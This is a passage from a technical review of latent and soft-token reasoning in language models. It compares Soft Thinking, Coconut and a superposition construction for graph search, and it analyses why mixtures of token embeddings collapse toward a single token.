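Σ_k p_k P(y | e_k) ≈ P(y | Σ_k p_k e_k)

The two sides are equal if P(y) depends linearly on the input vector. If the model treats a 60–40 mixture as the first token alone, the right-hand side becomes P(y | e_1), and the second token has no influence.

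Soft Thinking raised the average score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four mathematics and science benchmarks and shortened its output by 11.6%. Later tests did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the same model averaged 80.1% on eight benchmarks with Soft Thinking and 82.4% with ordinary sampled reasoning. Two other models scored 3.8 and 6.4 points lower with Soft Thinking. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also found shorter reasoning but slightly lower accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

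*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a different method, Coconut, which feeds the final hidden state back as the next input. Training begins with written reasoning and replaces it, stage by stage, with these latent steps. The objective trains each latent step only to help predict what follows, not to encode the sentence it replaces.

### A proof for graph search

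The best theoretical case for parallel reasoning comes from Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*. A prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, a starting vertex and two candidate destinations, and the model must say which destination it can reach. Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and G→F, and the question is whether A leads to D or F. Reasoning in words might follow C to E and have to go back. In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the latent steps are instead

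after one step: (e_A + e_B + e_C) / √3

after two steps: (e_A + e_B + e_C + e_D + e_E) / √5

Each is the sum of all vertices reached so far, rescaled to length 1. At the end, the model compares the two candidates' inner products with the last sum. These are 0.45 for D and 0 for F.

Two transformer layers are enough to add the next set of reachable vertices to the sum. The first layer copies the start and end of each edge onto a single token. In the second layer, the current latent step attends to every edge whose start is already in the sum and adds that edge's end. An MLP then removes small stray contributions and makes the remaining weights equal, so no vertex can gradually dominate the sum.

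The number of steps needed grows with the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected vertices. The best known method for written reasoning in fixed-depth transformers takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n vertices. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so this comparison covers only known methods.

The construction also requires the token embeddings to be at right angles to each other, so the hidden state must have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The construction therefore mixes embeddings without any feature superposition. Most language models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in their hidden state.

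Zhu and colleagues set these weights by hand, but also trained a two-layer model from scratch. With latent steps, it answered almost every question correctly. The same model trained to write out its reasoning scored about 75%, and a 12-layer version scored 83%; guessing would score 50%. The latent steps had larger inner products with reachable vertices than with unreachable ones, and the largest were with the vertices reached most recently.

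### Soft tokens in ordinary models

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for such mixtures in ordinary models, fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch. For ordinary models, they used Soft Thinking and ran QwQ-32B twice every 50 steps, once with the mixture and once with only its most likely token. The hidden states from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. Their average entropy, −Σ p log p, was 0.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a two-token mixture with an entropy of 0.18 puts 95–96% of its weight on one token. Even a network that preserved every mixture perfectly would therefore produce similar states in the two runs.

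A further test gave the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens equal weight. The middle-layer states still nearly matched those for the top token alone, perhaps because the preceding text already favoured that token. But the other tokens had some effect. With three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96.8% to 94.0%, and the reasoning became about a third longer.

Wu and colleagues mixed two tokens 60–40 at points where they led to very different predictions. They used the logit lens to compare the mixture with each token alone. In the first two or three layers, the mixture showed words associated with both tokens, but after that, words from the 60% token took over. They also found that adding random noise to the mixture weights improved on both plain Soft Thinking and written reasoning. The noise can let a less likely token dominate now and then, as ordinary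 sampling does, so the improvement doesn't require parallel reasoning.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse to pretraining. In Pythia-1B, equal mixtures of random tokens produced low-entropy final predictions, while the same network with random weights produced predictions close to the maximum entropy. The difference emerged gradually during training. But a network with random weights makes high-entropy predictions from any input, so this result is poor evidence that it keeps a mixture intact.

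### Removing the latent steps

A more direct test for trained models is to remove the latent steps and see whether accuracy falls. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this on ProsQA, a set of graph questions written as sentences such as "Every dax is a wug." Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the test on ProsQA and on arithmetic problems.

| Coconut model | Tested by | Task | With latent steps | Without |
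|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Graph questions | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Graph questions | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Aswal and colleagues | Graph questions | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Aswal and colleagues | Arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Two layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Simplified graph questions | 94.5% | 13.8% |

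Models fine-tuned with Coconut's standard sequence of stages, including two larger ones not in the table, lost at most one point on the graph questions. A variant that Aswal and colleagues trained with some stages out of sequence fell further, from 96.0% to 91.8%. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined, the final answer already dominated the probabilities at the first latent step, whereas a model reasoning in words moved through the intermediate vertices. The models trained in the standard way had evidently learned to get the answer directly from the question.

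The arithmetic result shows that fine-tuned models can depend on latent steps, but it isn't evidence of superposition, because Aswal and colleagues rarely found two different intermediate results in one arithmetic step. They also found signs of superposition in a control model that feeds no hidden states back. In this model, fixed, learned tokens replaced the hidden states that Coconut feeds back. It scored 95.4% on the graph questions and showed the same apparent breadth-first search, with probability moving towards the vertices that led to the answer.

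The model trained from scratch is the best candidate for real superposition. Its latent steps gave the correct next vertex the most probability and left a substantial share for other neighbours, and removing them sharply lowered its score, to 13.8%. Guessing between the two destinations would give 50%, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Removing the steps probably also created a kind of prompt the model could not handle. The fine-tuned models' scores came from comparing only the probabilities of the two destinations, which makes such a low score much less likely.

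The drop also varied between training runs. Over three runs, the two-layer model's average fell from 96.0% to 30.9%, while eight-layer models fell only from 83.4% to 67.9%. Deeper models seem to compute more of the answer without latent steps.

Width had a larger effect on accuracy than depth. Two-layer models scored 67% with 128 dimensions, 75% with 256 and 92% with 384, although the vocabulary had only 40 symbols. This roughly fits the construction for graph search, which uses three blocks, each with one dimension per symbol, and additional dimensions for token positions. With 40 symbols, the three blocks take up 120 dimensions.

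### Stronger mixtures

Backour avoided the problem of nearly pure soft tokens by choosing the weights directly. He made a vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", put it in the blank in "What color is [_]?", and asked for a one-word answer. If the model preserved the mixture, it would answer "red" with 50% probability and "green" and "blue" with 25% each. On average across six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the model gave 99.5% probability to the colour of the most heavily weighted word.

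For a larger test he used 1,000 questions with two-word mixtures, such as "rocket" and "turtle" in a question about speed. Let h(w) be the hidden state when the first word has weight w. The recovered weight is

α(w) = (h(w) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

It gives the position of the mixed state along the line between the two pure states. If h(0) is (0, 0), h(1) is (4, 0) and h(0.7) is (3.8, 1), the recovered weight is 0.95, so a 70% mixture has become nearly pure. Backour's score is 1 if the recovered weight always equals the requested one, and 0 if it jumps from 0 to 1 at an even mixture. He compared each trained model with five copies that had random weights. The final-layer scores were:

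| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

This comparison is better than the entropy-based one because the recovered weight doesn't depend on how confident the predictions are. The architecture alone distorts mixtures somewhat. Training makes the distortion much worse, generally more so in larger models, but the comparison doesn't show which aspect of training is responsible.

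### How feedback turns 70% into 99%

A mixture can collapse even if every layer preserves it perfectly. Averaging two final states makes the softmax combine their predictions as a geometric mixture, which amplifies differences. Soft Thinking then feeds the resulting weights into the next step, which amplifies the differences again.

Take two tokens, A and B, and let w be the weight on A. Backour works with u = 2w − 1, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an even mixture and −1 for pure B. Let L be half the difference between the log-odds of A over B after a pure A and after a pure B. If neither token has an overall advantage, the next value is

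u′ = tanh(Lu / 2)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 99% after A and 1% after B, as with "coffee" and "tea" earlier, so L is 4.6. A 70% share for A (u = 0.4) then becomes 86% after one step, 97% after two and 99% after three. Averaging the probabilities instead would leave it at 69.2% after two steps.

Near an even mixture, each step multiplies u by about L/2, so any initial majority grows when L is above 2 and shrinks when it is below. In the symmetric case, L = 2 means that the model gives each token a probability of 88% after itself. With L = 1, a share of 70% falls to 60%, 55% and 52%, while a share of 30% rises to 40%, 45% and 48%. Both tokens stay in the mixture, but after a few steps you can no longer tell which one started with more weight.

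If the model prefers one of the tokens whichever came before, the rule becomes

u′ = tanh((b + Lu) / 2)

where b is the average of the two log-odds. This constant acts much like label-word bias. With L = 4.6 and b = 2, a 30% share for A rises to 54% and then 91%, so the token that began in the minority wins.

Backour measured L and b in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B over 50 steps. L was mostly above 2, and b was much smaller. He then divided the measured values of L by a range of constants and found that the behaviour changed near 2. This result adds little, because he computed it with the same formula that predicts the threshold.

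Simply softening the weights therefore replaces one failure with another. Preserving a mixture would require a correction that varies with the context. Backour proves that, for K candidates, this correction may need at least K − 1 numbers computed from the context. Coconut avoids this loop because it feeds back the hidden state without applying the softmax, but the other sources of distortion remain.

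### An ambiguous country

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the collapse through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mixed the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 country pairs and 40 sentences. For each mixture, they measured where the hidden state lay between the two pure states, which is the same quantity as Backour's recovered weight.

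In the early layers, this position changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the network's depth, the state stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the mixture changed. Most of the sharpening happened between 21% and 42% of the depth.

For the mixtures that were most ambiguous on average, individual states in early layers lay near the midpoint between the two countries. In later layers, most lay near one country or the other, depending on the sentence. An average over sentences would still be near the middle, so it could easily look like a preserved mixture.

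The Jacobian lens gave a similar result. For ambiguous inputs, it showed neither country clearly in the early layers and at least one by 38% of the depth. The sharp switch is not just a product of the lens, because the measurement of position doesn't use it.

The studies differ on how early the collapse occurs. Wu and colleagues saw one token begin to dominate after two or three layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score Backour measured fell from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way through the model and 0.33 at the end. The models and mixtures differ, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so there may be no single depth at which mixtures collapse.

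### Uncertain inputs and uncertain outputs

The collapse of an embedding mixture is compatible with an output spread over several words. The collapse settles which word the model has received, while the output expresses uncertainty about which word comes next. Suppose a question about colour gets "red" 60% of the time and "white" 40% for "wine", and "blue" 60% and "green" 40% for "sea". For an equal mixture of "wine" and "sea", the possible outputs include:

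| Treatment of the mixture | Red | White | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words kept, probabilities averaged | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Collapsed to "wine" | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The second output is still uncertain, although "sea" has disappeared. An experimenter who measured only its entropy could mistake it for a preserved mixture.

In ordinary training, every input is exactly one token, so the model never has to handle uncertainty about which token it received. But the same context can continue in several ways, and the loss trains the model to give each continuation its proper probability. Training with latent steps also gives the model input vectors that are not the embeddings of any token, which may be why the clearest signs of superposition come from models trained this way from scratch. Even in those models, some of the spread over neighbouring vertices may be ordinary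 uncertainty about the next vertex, which they were trained to predict.

Prompts that mix several tasks do not conflict with the collapse either, because they contain only ordinary tokens and the uncertainty about the task arises inside the network. Averaging two task vectors in a middle layer of Llama-3 8B also gave both tasks' answers substantial probability, but that average entered the network after the early layers and represented tasks rather than the identity of an input token.

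Choosing a single token does not erase the alternatives, because later positions can still attend to the earlier position, whose hidden states helped produce the whole distribution. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues question whether mixing tokens is even desirable, because many of the mixtures they examined combined punctuation marks or formatting characters. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, reflects uncertainty about syntax. They suggest that a model would probably need to combine whole reasoning strategies to explore different solutions in parallel.
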